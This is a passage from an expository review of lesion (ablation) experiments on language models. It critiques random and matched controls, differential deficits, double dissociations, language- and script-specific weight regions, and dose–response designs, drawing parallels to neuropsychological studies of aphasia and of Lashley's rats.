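Three or five draws are too few in every row, but the likely error depends on the share. With small shares, the draws will probably all miss the critical part and understate the possible damage. With large shares, only some draws will include it, so the average depends on luck. This problem affects Roll and colleagues' milder lesions, because they drew one random mask per condition and a mask with 25% severity has a one in four chance of removing any given super weight in the matrix. At 75% severity, they repeated the lesions with other random draws, and their results did not depend critically on the draw.

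It helps to report every draw, or at least the median and the range. But more draws would not necessarily make the control a good match for a core lesion. Of 299 draws of 1% of the weights, about 296 would spare any given critical weight, so the typical result would still come from a working model. Researchers who suspect particular weights could instead zero those weights and choose the rest of the lesion at random. If this control did as much harm as the core lesion, most of the core would be irrelevant to the collapse.

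### Localised units and random units in picture naming

In a study of picture naming, damaging random units reproduced the answers of people with aphasia about as well as damaging carefully chosen ones. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model that processes images as well as text, and had it name the drawings in a standard aphasia test. They sorted its answers into seven categories, such as correct, related in meaning ("corn" for peas), invented word and no response. Then they looked for lesions that reproduced the answers of 278 people with aphasia caused by a stroke.

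They mostly added random noise to weights rather than zeroing them. They varied the layer, the share of its 5,120 units affected, and the strength of the noise, which gave 4,000 combinations. A lesion counted as a good match for a patient if, in at least six of the seven answer categories, its count was as close to the patient's as one would expect from the same person taking the test twice.

In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues added noise to the units whose activity varied most between pictures. These lesions matched 58.3% of patients, judged by the median over 20 random seeds. Lesions of the same number of random units matched 59.4%. The best settings were the same in both versions for 264 of the 278 patients. They conclude that a lesion's effect depends on its layer, extent and noise level, not on which units it affects.

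A simpler explanation, however, is that the lesions were too large for their location to matter much. The study lists the best settings for six example patients, and for five of them the lesion covered at least half of the layer's units. Two lesions that each cover 80% of the same layer share at least three quarters of their units, and at 100% they are identical. With that much overlap, localised and random lesions could hardly have produced different results, even if a small group of units were vital for naming. A comparison restricted to lesions of 10% or 20% would be a much stronger test.

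The choice of units did make some difference. Yang and colleagues found a good match for 97.8% of patients when they took the best of 50 random seeds for each patient's settings, but for only 55.8% when they took the median over the same seeds. The layer, share and noise level were fixed, so only the random choices differed between seeds, and for many patients those choices determined whether the lesion was a match.

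Results appear to depend more on the random draw with zeroing than with noise. In an earlier comparison with 81 patients, the number of good matches ranged from 74 to 81 across ten seeds with added noise. With zeroing, it ranged from 60 to 76 across six seeds using one method and from 48 to 81 across nine seeds using another. A unit with noisy weights still responds to its input, whereas zeroing can remove something essential all at once. The finding that localised and random units are interchangeable under noise may therefore not hold for zeroing.

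The result also doesn't contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues. They looked for units that distinguish sentences from non-words, and Yang and colleagues looked for units that distinguish one picture from another. These may be different units, and a model may depend on them to different degrees.

### Matching on more than number

A stricter control matches the targeted lesion's make-up as well as its size. The experimenter divides the model's parts into groups, such as by layer and type, and randomly picks as many parts from each group as the targeted lesion removes from it. If the lesion removes 600 attention weights from layer 3 and 400 feed-forward weights from layer 20, so does the control. In the hybrid model, matching by layer position would have kept layer 0 out of the control.

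| Also matched on | Explanation it rules out | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The lesion hit a more sensitive depth | Type of component |
| Component type | Attention is more fragile than the feed-forward blocks, or the reverse | Size of the weights |
| Weight size | The lesion removed larger numbers | How far the model relies on them |
| Importance score | The lesion removed parts that matter more for the task | Whatever the score fails to capture |

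Matching by layer and type makes little difference when a lesion is large and its weights are scattered. If a random 1% of a model's weights are removed, a matrix with 17 million weights loses about 168,000, give or take a few hundred. So even if Cui and colleagues drew their random lesion from the whole model, each large matrix would have lost almost exactly 1%, as in the core lesion. Their control could still have removed much smaller and less important weights than the core lesion did.

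When the importance score is the product of a weight and its gradient, large weights tend to score highly, so weight size is an obvious thing to match. One could sort each matrix into bands by absolute size and draw equally many weights from every band. Matching matters most in sparse models, where most weights are already zero and zeroing them does nothing. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, avoided this problem by drawing their random controls only from nonzero weights, with the same number from each matrix as in the targeted lesion, but they did not match the weights by size. In 16 of 18 comparisons, zeroing the 10,000 top-ranked weights raised the loss more than the random controls did on average.

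In a different experiment, on units, they matched by layer, type and importance score together. They trained small transformers to supply the next step of simple logical proofs. An elementary task might be proving "p and q" from p and q. A composite task combines such steps, as in proving "(p and q) or r". For each task they searched for a circuit, a set of units that keeps the model's answers correct when all other units are fixed at their average values.

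Sheng and Fu call a unit a bridge node if it belongs to the circuit for a composite task but not to the circuits for the elementary tasks it combines. In a model with 75% of its weights held at zero, fixing all the bridge nodes at their average values lowered accuracy on every composite task, in one case from 97.5% to 29.5%. Accuracy on the elementary tasks stayed at 99.5% or more.

They then compared bridge nodes with other units of the same type in the same layer that had nearly the same score from the circuit search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the range over three random draws.

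| Composite task | Intact | Matched bridge nodes removed | Matched controls removed | Elementary tasks, matched controls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or r | 100 | 96.5–97 | 1–8.5 | 0–25 |
| (p or q) and r | 99.5 | 94–94.5 | 0–1 | 0–41 |
| (p and q) or (r and s) | 99 | 79–85.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (p and q) and r | 99.5 | 80.5–86 | 0 | 0–1.5 |
| (p or q) or r | 97.5 | 84–92 | 0 | 0 |

The control units matched the targeted units in number, layer, type and score, but removing them did far more damage, probably because of how they were matched. A unit that scores as high as a bridge node is usually in the composite circuit too. Any unit in that circuit that isn't a bridge node must also belong to the circuit of an elementary task. The controls therefore probably consisted largely of units that both kinds of task need.

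Such a destructive control can make a targeted lesion look selective even when it does nothing. Sheng and Fu define the selectivity of a lesion as the drop on the composite task minus the average drop on the elementary ones, and they subtract the control's selectivity from that of the bridge nodes. In a dense model (one without enforced zeros), removing all the bridge nodes for "(p or q) or r" left composite accuracy at 30%, exactly where it had been. Yet the matched bridge nodes had a relative selectivity of +70 points. That is the figure one would get if the bridge lesion had no effect and the control reduced every task to zero:

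0 − (30 − 100) = +70

The control model loses more accuracy on the elementary tasks only because it was better at them before the lesion. Sheng and Fu warn that the measure can be positive even when the bridge nodes have little effect, and they also report the raw accuracies.

Strict matching also shrinks the lesion, because targets without a counterpart are left out. For "(p and q) or (r and s)", the sparse model had 20,415 bridge nodes, but Sheng and Fu could match only 5,959 of them. Removing the full set lowered accuracy to 46%, while removing only the matched nodes lowered it to about 80% or 85%. Even a good control for the matched nodes may reveal little about the rest.

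This difficulty is severe for a core lesion. Cui and colleagues removed the top-scoring 1% of each component, so no remaining weight in the same component scores higher. Weights with equal scores might exist in other components or layers, where the cut-off differed, but using them would give up the match on layer and type. A lesion aimed at one language is easier to match, because other weights can have the same total score without favouring that language. For the core, the only way to get an equally damaging control may be to vary the control's size until the damage is the same.

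## When uneven losses show specificity

Researchers can avoid searching for an equally damaging control by testing a single lesioned model on two functions. If its French gets much worse but its English does not, the English score indicates how much general damage the lesion did, and the rest of the French loss looks specific. This argument can fail because two tests can respond very differently to the same loss of competence, a problem psychologists encountered decades ago when comparing patients with healthy people.

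### The same loss on two tests

In the usual design, described by Baron and Treiman (1980) in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, researchers give two groups an experimental task, which depends on the ability of interest, and a control task, which measures the other things the experimental task requires. If the groups differ more on the experimental task than on the control task, the result is called a differential deficit. Baron and Treiman warn that this may happen only because the experimental task has more discriminating power, meaning its scores separate able people from less able ones more sharply.

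Patients often do worse than healthy people at everything. When they do, the more reliable of two tests (the one with less random error in its scores) will show the larger deficit. In *Problems in the measurement of cognitive deficit*, Chapman and Chapman (1973) argued that artefacts like this confounded most of the several dozen studies of differential deficit published each year. In a 1984 commentary in *Current Contents*, they extended the warning to brain-damaged patients, children and other low-scoring groups.

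A standard formula from test theory shows how large the artefact can be:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

Here k is the test's discriminating power. Suppose a model needs the same ability for both grammar and arithmetic, and a lesion lowers this ability from 3 to 1.

| Test | Difficulty | k | Intact | Lesioned | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0 | 1 | 95% | 73% | 22 |
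| Arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| Very hard arithmetic | 5 | 1 | 12% | 2% | 10 |
| Arithmetic with noisier scores | 2 | 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 24 |

The same lesion seems to have damaged arithmetic in particular when we use the ordinary arithmetic test, but grammar when we use the very hard one. On the hard test, the arithmetic score was already near the floor, so it had little room to fall.

Chapman and Chapman advise researchers to match the two tasks on reliability, score distribution and item difficulty, using only healthy people's scores. For language models, one could choose items so that the scores of intact models of various sizes have the same average and spread on both tasks. The matching should exclude lesioned models, because matching on their scores would remove the difference under study.

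Measuring loss instead of accuracy removes the ceiling, but a lesion with no specific target can still raise the loss more on one kind of text than another. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* reports that zeroing a random 3% of LLaMA2-7B's weights raised the loss by 0.09 nats per token on English text and 0.22 on Malayalam text. The weights were chosen at random, so the difference can't come from targeting Malayalam. The difference per word is even larger, because LLaMA2 splits a Malayalam word into many more tokens than an English one.

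LLaMA2 had seen far more English than Malayalam, and such differences matter in small simulated networks. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), trained networks on items of different frequencies and then removed connections. The networks learned frequent items sooner and lost them later. But frequency can't be the whole explanation for LLaMA2, because its loss on Indonesian rose by only 0.08 nats.

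### Crossing two lesions

The classic answer to a differential deficit is a double dissociation, in which one lesion harms function X more than Y and another harms Y more than X. If arithmetic is just the more sensitive test, every lesion should harm it more than grammar. A lesion that harms grammar more would refute that explanation.

But the definition is too weak. As Bullinaria recounts, the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice pointed out in 1988 that a single resource can produce this pattern if two tasks depend on it in different ways. Suppose grammar and arithmetic both have a difficulty of 1, but k is 3 for grammar and 1 for arithmetic. The intact model has an ability of 4, lesion A reduces it to 2, and lesion B reduces it to 0.

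| Model | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 95% |
| Lesion A | 95% | 73% |
| Lesion B | 5% | 27% |

Lesion A lowers the grammar score by 5 points and the arithmetic score by 22. Lesion B lowers them by 95 and 68. This pattern meets the definition of a double dissociation, even though there is only one ability and lesion B removes more of it than lesion A does. Shallice called such a pattern a resource artefact.

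The artefact can be recognised because the model with lesion B does worse on both tests. If both tests depend on one ability and scores on both rise with it, the lesion that spares more of that ability must give the higher score on each. A stricter double dissociation therefore compares the two lesions on each test, and requires the model with lesion A to score higher on grammar and the model with lesion B to score higher on arithmetic. One shared ability can't produce this pattern, however difficult or discriminating the tests are.

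Bullinaria describes two patients with reading disorders who show the strict pattern. One, KT, read every non-word and regular word correctly but only 47% of irregular words, whose spelling breaks the usual rules. The other, WB, read 90% of real words but couldn't read even the simplest non-words. KT was better at non-words and WB was better at irregular words, so neither patient could have just lost more of a general reading ability than the other.

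### What a double dissociation leaves open

The argument from crossing assumes that more of the shared quantity helps on both tests, but sometimes it helps on one and hurts on the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example from ArabicMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in Arabic. After they removed weights that mattered mainly for Arabic, the average probability of option A rose from 0.36 to 0.64. On questions where A was not the correct answer, accuracy fell from 25.6% to 1.5%.

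Zhang and colleagues left out the questions whose correct answer was A, so a model that always chose A would score zero on the questions they kept and 100% on the ones they omitted. A lesion that strengthened the preference for A would lower accuracy on the kept questions and raise it on the omitted ones, and a lesion that weakened the preference would do the opposite, even if neither lesion changed anything else. The drop to 1.5% is therefore a poor measure of how much Arabic the model lost. The drop does seem specific to Arabic, because the same lesion lowered accuracy on the English test MMLU only from 42.5% to 39.3%.

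A more common objection is that double dissociations don't show that the two functions belong to separate modules, as neuropsychologists had concluded. Bullinaria credits Dunn and Kirsner (1988) with showing that this inference can't generally be justified. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) then gave a counterexample, a network that pronounces words by way of their meaning and has no separable components.

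The network learned 40 words, each with a set of features representing its meaning. Connections ran from letters through hidden units to meaning, and a group of "clean-up" units helped the network settle on the right meaning. Damage to the connections from letters to hidden units mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete words, which relied more on clean-up because they had more features. Bullinaria compares this with two patients. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

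Bullinaria sees little conflict between this result and his own view that large, fully distributed networks show only single dissociations. The two damaged places contributed to different degrees to the two kinds of word, and he thinks the only dispute is whether to call them modules. A strict crossing refutes the idea that a single quantity, general competence, explains every loss, whether or not the network has modules.

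But general damage may vary in kind as well as amount. Bullinaria also reports that global damage can produce a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones. How fast the network lost each type of item depended on the kind of damage, such as removing connections or hidden units. Two general lesions could therefore each do more harm to a different type of item.

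Chance can also produce false double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a single-mechanism network as the tails of a bell curve. Suppose random lesions harm grammar and arithmetic equally on average, but the difference between the two losses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. Out of 1,000 lesions, about 23 will harm grammar by at least 10 points more than arithmetic, and about 23 will do the opposite. A researcher who picks one lesion from each group will appear to have found a double dissociation. Choosing lesion targets before testing and repeating the test on new data guard against this.

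The spread is especially wide in small networks, because removing a single unit can change the output a lot. Bullinaria recommends using many more hidden units than the task needs. But size alone does not protect a transformer, since even models with billions of parameters can have super weights, which are individual weights whose removal severely damages the model.

Nick Chater, who had worked with Bullinaria on such simulations, concludes that double dissociation is not, as a general principle, a reliable guide to cognitive structure, and that each case must be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. His approach is reasonable for lesions aimed at single languages.

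### Six languages and six lesions

Zhang and colleagues looked for "monolingual regions" in LLaMA2-7B by taking the top-scoring 1% of weights for each of six languages. They then removed every weight from each language's set that was also in the top or bottom 1% for any of the other five. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since a weight in the top 1% for Russian and the top 1.1% for Spanish would count as Russian only. Finally, they zeroed one region at a time.

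Removing the Russian region raised perplexity from 12.1 to 41.4 on Russian text and from 9.4 to 22.6 on Ukrainian text. Perplexity changed little on the nine other languages in the main results. The table converts the perplexities for the six targeted languages into increases in loss, in nats.

| Region removed | Arabic text | Spanish text | Russian text | Chinese text | Korean text | Vietnamese text |
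|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.99 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Spanish | 0.05 | 1.33 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Russian | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.23 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Chinese | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Korean | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 1.56 |

The matching lesion has the largest number in every column, so any two of these lesions cross in the strict sense. For example, the Russian lesion does far more damage than the Spanish one on Russian text, but less on Spanish text. If the lesions differed only in how much general damage they did, their order would be the same in every column.

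These uneven losses are much better evidence of specificity than anything from the core lesion. The model still works well in the languages the lesion didn't target, which rules out a general collapse. Comparisons within a column are also more reliable than comparisons within a row, because a nat of loss per token doesn't mean the same thing in different languages. So it would be risky to conclude from the first and fourth rows that LLaMA2 stores Arabic more separately than Chinese.

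### Language or script

The lesions also harmed untargeted languages, which offers a clue to what the regions contain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Russian lesion harmed Ukrainian because both are Slavic languages with similar sentence structure. But both also use the Cyrillic alphabet, which could explain the harm too.

Persian helps to separate these explanations because it uses a version of the Arabic alphabet but is an Indo-European language, related to Russian and Spanish and not to Arabic. Removing the Arabic region raised the loss on Persian text by 1.90 nats, more than the Russian lesion raised the loss on Russian. Persian's many Arabic loanwords may account for part of this increase, but much of the "Arabic" region probably handles Arabic letters.

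Script alone doesn't explain other cases. The Spanish lesion raised the loss on Italian and Portuguese by about 0.6 nats each but on Vietnamese by only 0.05, although all four languages use Latin letters. Japanese shares many characters with Chinese, but its grammar is closer to that of Korean. Its loss rose by 0.17 nats after the Chinese lesion and by 0.32 after the Korean one.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested the role of script in Llama and Gemma models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for units that are often active in one language and rarely in others. If such units represented Hindi itself, the same units should turn up when Hindi is written in Latin letters. So Verma and colleagues transliterated text from several languages and identified the units again.

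They measured the overlap between two sets of units with the Jaccard index, the number of shared units divided by the number of distinct units across both sets. Two sets of 100 units that share 30 have an index of 30/170, or 0.18. The overlap between a language in its own script and the same language in Latin letters was usually below 0.3. The overlap between the Latin-letter version and English was near zero, so the models weren't processing the text as English either. The larger models translated the Latin-letter text fairly well, so an inability to process it doesn't explain the low overlap.

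Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap between the units identified on normal and shuffled text was often above 0.7. This suggests that most of these units respond to letters or words rather than syntax. Zeroing the units still identified after shuffling multiplied Hindi perplexity by 2.79 in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 1.06 for matched random units, so the model's Hindi performance depended on them.

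Another of their experiments shows that perplexity can hide the loss of a language. They took neurons tied to Hindi in its native script and replaced their activity with its average on English text. Perplexity fell to 0.31 of its original value, but the model had switched to writing fluent English. In Llama-3-8B, ablating such neurons instead multiplied perplexity by 7.74.

Verma and colleagues studied units and not weights, so their findings don't transfer directly to the regions that Zhang and colleagues studied. Still, a lesion can be specific to something other than a language. The Russian and Arabic lesions would also show a strict crossing if one had only damaged the model's ability to process the Cyrillic alphabet and the other its ability to process the Arabic alphabet.

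### French lesions and French listeners

Cui and colleagues chose their language-specific weights differently. For each language they ranked all N weights by importance and converted the ranks into a scale from 0 to 1:

P = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

Taking 1 as the most important weight, a weight's score for French is its position for French minus the higher of its two other positions:

French score = P(French) − max(P(English), P(Chinese))

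A weight ranked at 0.95 for French, 0.40 for English and 0.30 for Chinese scores 0.55. A weight vital to all three languages, at 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997, scores only 0.001, so these lesions leave out most of the core. But a weight at 0.60, 0.05 and 0.04 also scores 0.55, although it is only moderately important for French. Large differences in rank are probably more common in the middle of the scale than at the top, where a weight can lose much of its importance and still outrank nearly all others. This may be why zeroing the top 1% did much less harm than the core lesion.

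After these lesions, the embeddings of the three languages stayed in separate clusters. Brain predictivity fell most for listeners whose native language matched the lesion. Cui and colleagues show this for one example model, Mistral-8B. The English and French lesions each affected both English and French listeners more than Chinese ones, which Cui and colleagues attribute to the similarity between English and French.

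If the pattern holds strictly, with each group of listeners most affected by the lesion for its own language, a general collapse can't explain it. But the confound remains within each language. The French lesion may have made the model worse at French in general, which should worsen its embeddings of a French audiobook even if no particular feature of French is involved.

Comparing groups of listeners can't settle this, because each listener heard the story in only one language. Only the French listeners' scores depend on how well the model handles French, so we would expect any lesion that damages French and spares the other two languages to lower only their scores.

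The pattern also doesn't show that brains process French in a special way. Even if all 112 listeners performed exactly the same operations whatever language they heard, the model with the French lesion would still predict the French listeners worse, because they are the only group for whom it received French text. Cui and colleagues take the matched-language losses as support for language-specific specialisations within a shared system, but the results are equally consistent with brains that process every language the same way.

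Differences in script could also contribute to the uneven losses. The model read a transcript, while the listeners only heard speech. If the French lesion impaired the model's handling of accented letters, or the Chinese lesion its handling of Chinese characters, brain predictivity would fall because the model could no longer read its input. A shared alphabet might also explain why the English and French lesions each lowered predictivity for both groups. Running the lesioned models on a Chinese transcript in Latin letters could test this, although even the intact models would probably predict the brain less well from such text.

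Cui and colleagues describe the impairments as selective but don't report each lesioned model's perplexity in each language. Zhang and colleagues' lesions to LLaMA2-7B raised the loss in the matched language by 0.34 to 2.99 nats, so the effect on French could be large. If it were only a few hundredths of a nat, lost competence would be an unlikely explanation, because AlKhamissi and colleagues found that brain predictivity was nearly flat among good models. If it were a whole nat, one would need to compare the lesion with a second one that harmed French just as much through other weights.

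### The Language Processing Index

To map where the language-specific lesions had their effects, Cui and colleagues computed a Language Processing Index (LPI) for each voxel:

LPI = (T_target − T_others) / (T_target + T_others + ε)

T_target is a scaled t-value for the loss of brain predictivity after the lesion aimed at the target language. T_others is the average of the scaled t-values for the other two languages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The index runs from about −1 to 1, and a high value means the target lesion has a stronger effect at that voxel than the other two lesions do on average.

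The scaling is the weak point. Cui and colleagues applied min–max scaling, which gives the smallest t-value on a map the value 0 and the largest the value 1:

T = (t − t_min) / (t_max − t_min)

They also set negative t-values to zero, presumably before the scaling, since the scaling would leave no negative values. They say the scaling makes the index reflect relative specificity instead of differences in effect size. It does remove those differences, because every map ends up with a maximum of 1, whether the lesion had a large effect or a barely detectable one.

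The invented numbers below assume that the three maps were scaled separately and that each has a minimum of 0.

| Lesion | Largest t-value on the map | t-value at one voxel | Scaled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| English | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Chinese | 12 | 6 | 0.5 |

The French LPI of this voxel is (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.29, which marks it as specialised for French even though the French lesion had the weakest effect there. With the original t-values, the same formula gives (3.6 − 8)/(3.6 + 8), or −0.38.

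The result also depends on a single extreme voxel. If one noisy voxel elsewhere had raised the French maximum from 4 to 8, the scaled value would be 0.45 and the LPI would drop to −0.05, with no change at the voxel itself.

Cui and colleagues kept only voxels where the target lesion had a significant effect, which removes the least reliable values. They then averaged the maps of all six models. Averaging reduces errors that differ between models, but it doesn't remove noise in the brain data, because all six maps come from the same recordings. Cui and colleagues interpreted the sparse, scattered patches in the final maps as localised specialisations, but noise could also produce such patches.

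What the index compares is also unclear. In the methods section, Cui and colleagues contrast the lesion for one language with those for the other two, but in the discussion they describe the index as a contrast between language-specific and core lesions. If each t-map comes from native speakers of the matching language, as a figure caption suggests, the French index compares French listeners with English and Chinese ones, so differences between the groups, including the French group's different scanner, would affect it as well.

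The LPI can suggest where the effects of the three lesions have different spatial patterns. It can't show how specific a lesion is, because that depends on the sizes of the effects, which the scaling removes. A simpler analysis would report the drop in correlation for each lesion in each group of listeners, in a table like the one for the six LLaMA2 lesions.

### Circuits for six tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built such a table for tasks instead of languages. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. To find each task's circuit, they scored each part of the model by its contribution to the answer on 1,000 examples and kept the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of them. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

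Their specificity gap for task A compares lesions on the same test:

gap = loss on A from A's circuit − average loss on A from the other five circuits

A sensitive test raises both terms of this gap, so its sensitivity cancels out. Averaging the gap over the six tasks also cancels the effect of a destructive circuit, which raises the gap for its own task but lowers it for the others. These contributions sum to zero if the effects of test and lesion are additive.

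The difference in harm between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's depended on the size of the parts that made up the circuits. When the parts were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, removing another task's circuit was almost as harmful as removing the task's own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under another. When the parts were single neurons in the feed-forward blocks, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

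For most tasks, lesioning the circuits of heads and blocks did more harm than lesioning random sets with the same number and types of parts. The circuits therefore passed the size-matched control used in many lesion studies, even though they were barely specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts: 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads directed much of its attention to the start-of-text marker, as heads do with an attention sink.

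The neuron circuits are fairly specific to a task, but they describe only a small part of how the model does it. The neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. Removing the neuron circuit for naming a recipient, a task Li and Janson also used, had no effect on that task.

### Language and three kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found domain-specific neurons in larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning). For each task, they disabled the 0.1% of neurons most important to it and tested the model on the other 45 tasks. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks from different domains.

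| Neurons disabled | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The domains were similar in difficulty, with average accuracies between 81% and 85% in the intact models. This meets one of Chapman and Chapman's conditions, though equal averages don't guarantee equal reliability. Performance in each domain also fell more when that domain's own neurons were lesioned than when other domains' neurons were. A difference in sensitivity between tests can't explain this pattern.

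The result for language is the most striking because all the reasoning tasks came as text, so a lesion that ruined the model's general ability to process text would have lowered accuracy on all of them. After lesions of the neurons for language, the models made grammatical errors but could mostly still reason. After lesions of the neurons for physical reasoning, they wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. These differences are evidence that the lesions damaged specific abilities, which gibberish from a lesioned model can't show.

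Han and colleagues' method of choosing neurons probably helped. Each problem came in two versions with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score was the difference in its activity between the two versions, multiplied by the effect of that activity on the answer. A neuron that is equally active for both versions scores zero, even if the model can't function without it. The method is therefore unlikely to select neurons that supply a constant signal, such as those behind massive activations. Cui and colleagues scored weights without this kind of contrast.

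The lesions in the main experiment were also mild. Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its value from the other version of the problem, so later layers received the kind of signals they normally receive. Zeroing the neurons gave similar results, which suggests that the choice of neurons mattered more than how they were disabled.

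## Dose–response lesions

Most of the experiments so far used a single lesion size and compared the lesioned model with the intact version. If that lesion was large enough to wreck the model, the comparison misses the effects of smaller ones. A dose–response experiment uses a series of lesions of increasing size. The experimenter ranks the parameters by some score, removes a small share from the top, and measures both the model's competence and the outcome of interest, then repeats this with larger shares until the model fails completely.

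The dose can also be the strength of the disturbance. Roll and colleagues varied the share of a matrix they zeroed, whereas Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, varied both the share of a layer they disturbed and the amount of noise they added. Cui and colleagues propose a series like Roll's, removing varying shares of the core.

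### Lashley's rats

The best-known dose–response experiments on brains are those the psychologist Karl Lashley published in a 1929 book. He destroyed different amounts of cortex in rats and counted their errors as they learned mazes. *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (Lashley and Wiley, 1933), a later summary, gives the correlation between lesion size and number of errors as 0.86 for a maze with eight blind alleys, 0.65 for three and 0.30 for one.

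The location of the lesion seemed hardly to matter, and Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, concluded that the rate of learning is "somehow a function of the total mass of tissue". The worry about perplexity inflation is much the same, except that Lashley presented the idea as a discovery about the cortex. If only the amount of damage matters, an experimenter can learn nothing about the removed part from the lesion's effect.

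But a gradual decline doesn't show that the parts are interchangeable. *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, a textbook account from W. W. Norton, explains that a rat learns a maze by touch, smell, hearing and sight, each of which could depend on its own small area of cortex. A larger lesion would destroy more of these areas, so errors would still rise steadily with lesion size.

Pooling lesions from different places can also hide differences between them. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reanalysed Lashley's data on rats that had learned a maze before surgery. Lashley had seen little serious loss after lesions of less than 15% of the cortex. Thomas grouped the 13 rats with lesions between 11.6% and 14.9% by the location of the damage. Five had clear damage to the parieto-occipital region, towards the back of the cortex, and made significantly more errors after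 surgery. Four had little or no damage there and showed no significant change. The remaining four, with damage to parietal and other areas, also got worse.

These groups are tiny, so the lack of a significant change in four rats is weak evidence. Lesion size also mattered, because five rats with lesions of less than 5% in the parieto-occipital region had no deficit. Thomas suggests that the regions have different dose–response curves, with a certain amount of parieto-occipital damage disrupting memory of a maze and much more damage needed to disrupt it in other areas.

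Even different curves would not show that the parieto-occipital region is specialised for mazes, because a gram of tissue there might matter more for everything a rat does. Testing this would require a second measure for each rat, such as its performance on an unrelated task.

### Broca and Wernicke units in OLMo

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, ran a modern version of the experiment on two related language models. OLMo is a dense model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 layers of 64 experts each, and every layer sends each token through eight of its experts. The researchers lesioned single experts in OLMoE and single feed-forward neurons in OLMo, and called both "units".

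They wanted units linked to two kinds of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with faulty grammar but understand speech fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers found and lesioned the units as follows:

1. They trained one copy of each model a little further on 313 samples of speech from people with Broca's aphasia, and another copy on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's aphasia.
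2. At every training step they multiplied each weight by its gradient, took the absolute value, and added up the results for all the weights in a unit. Zhang and colleagues used the same product to find their core region.
3. They ranked the units for each type of aphasia and lesioned the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% in the original model. In OLMoE, which has 1,024 experts, these doses come to about 5, 10, 15 and 20 experts.

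They disabled the units in two ways. One was to set a unit's output to zero. The other, Xavier re-initialisation, replaced its weights with random numbers drawn evenly from between −a and a, where

a = √(6 / (number of inputs + number of outputs))

Re-initialisation sets a unit's weights in a standard way used before training, so it erases what the unit has learned. Unlike a zeroed unit, which outputs nothing, a re-initialised unit keeps sending signals, but they are now meaningless. Wang and colleagues included this method because injured brain tissue can also remain active while working badly. In Li and Janson's terms, re-initialisation causes spoofing as well as deletion.

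The outcome measure was a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery, which tests spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. A formula combines the four scores into an Aphasia Quotient from 0 to 100, and people who score below 93.8 count as having aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so a drop of about one point would be enough for a diagnosis. The size of a drop is therefore more informative than whether the score falls below the cutoff.

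Wang and colleagues compared the targeted lesions with random lesions of the same number of units. In both models, the score fell steadily as the dose of either kind increased. Targeted lesions lowered the score more at the same dose, especially at higher doses, where the randomly lesioned models still scored fairly well. In OLMo, the curves for Broca and Wernicke units soon converged at low scores. In OLMoE, the score fell faster with lesions of the Wernicke units than of the Broca units, and the gap widened at around 2%. The chart of these scores covers only re-initialisation, so it doesn't show whether zeroing produced the same curves.

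Wang and colleagues conclude that the steady decline reflects clinical impairment, not just a generic loss of ability. The random lesions count against this conclusion, because removing more randomly chosen units, which have no particular link to aphasia, also lowered the score step by step. A graded decline shows only that the model did not collapse at the first dose.

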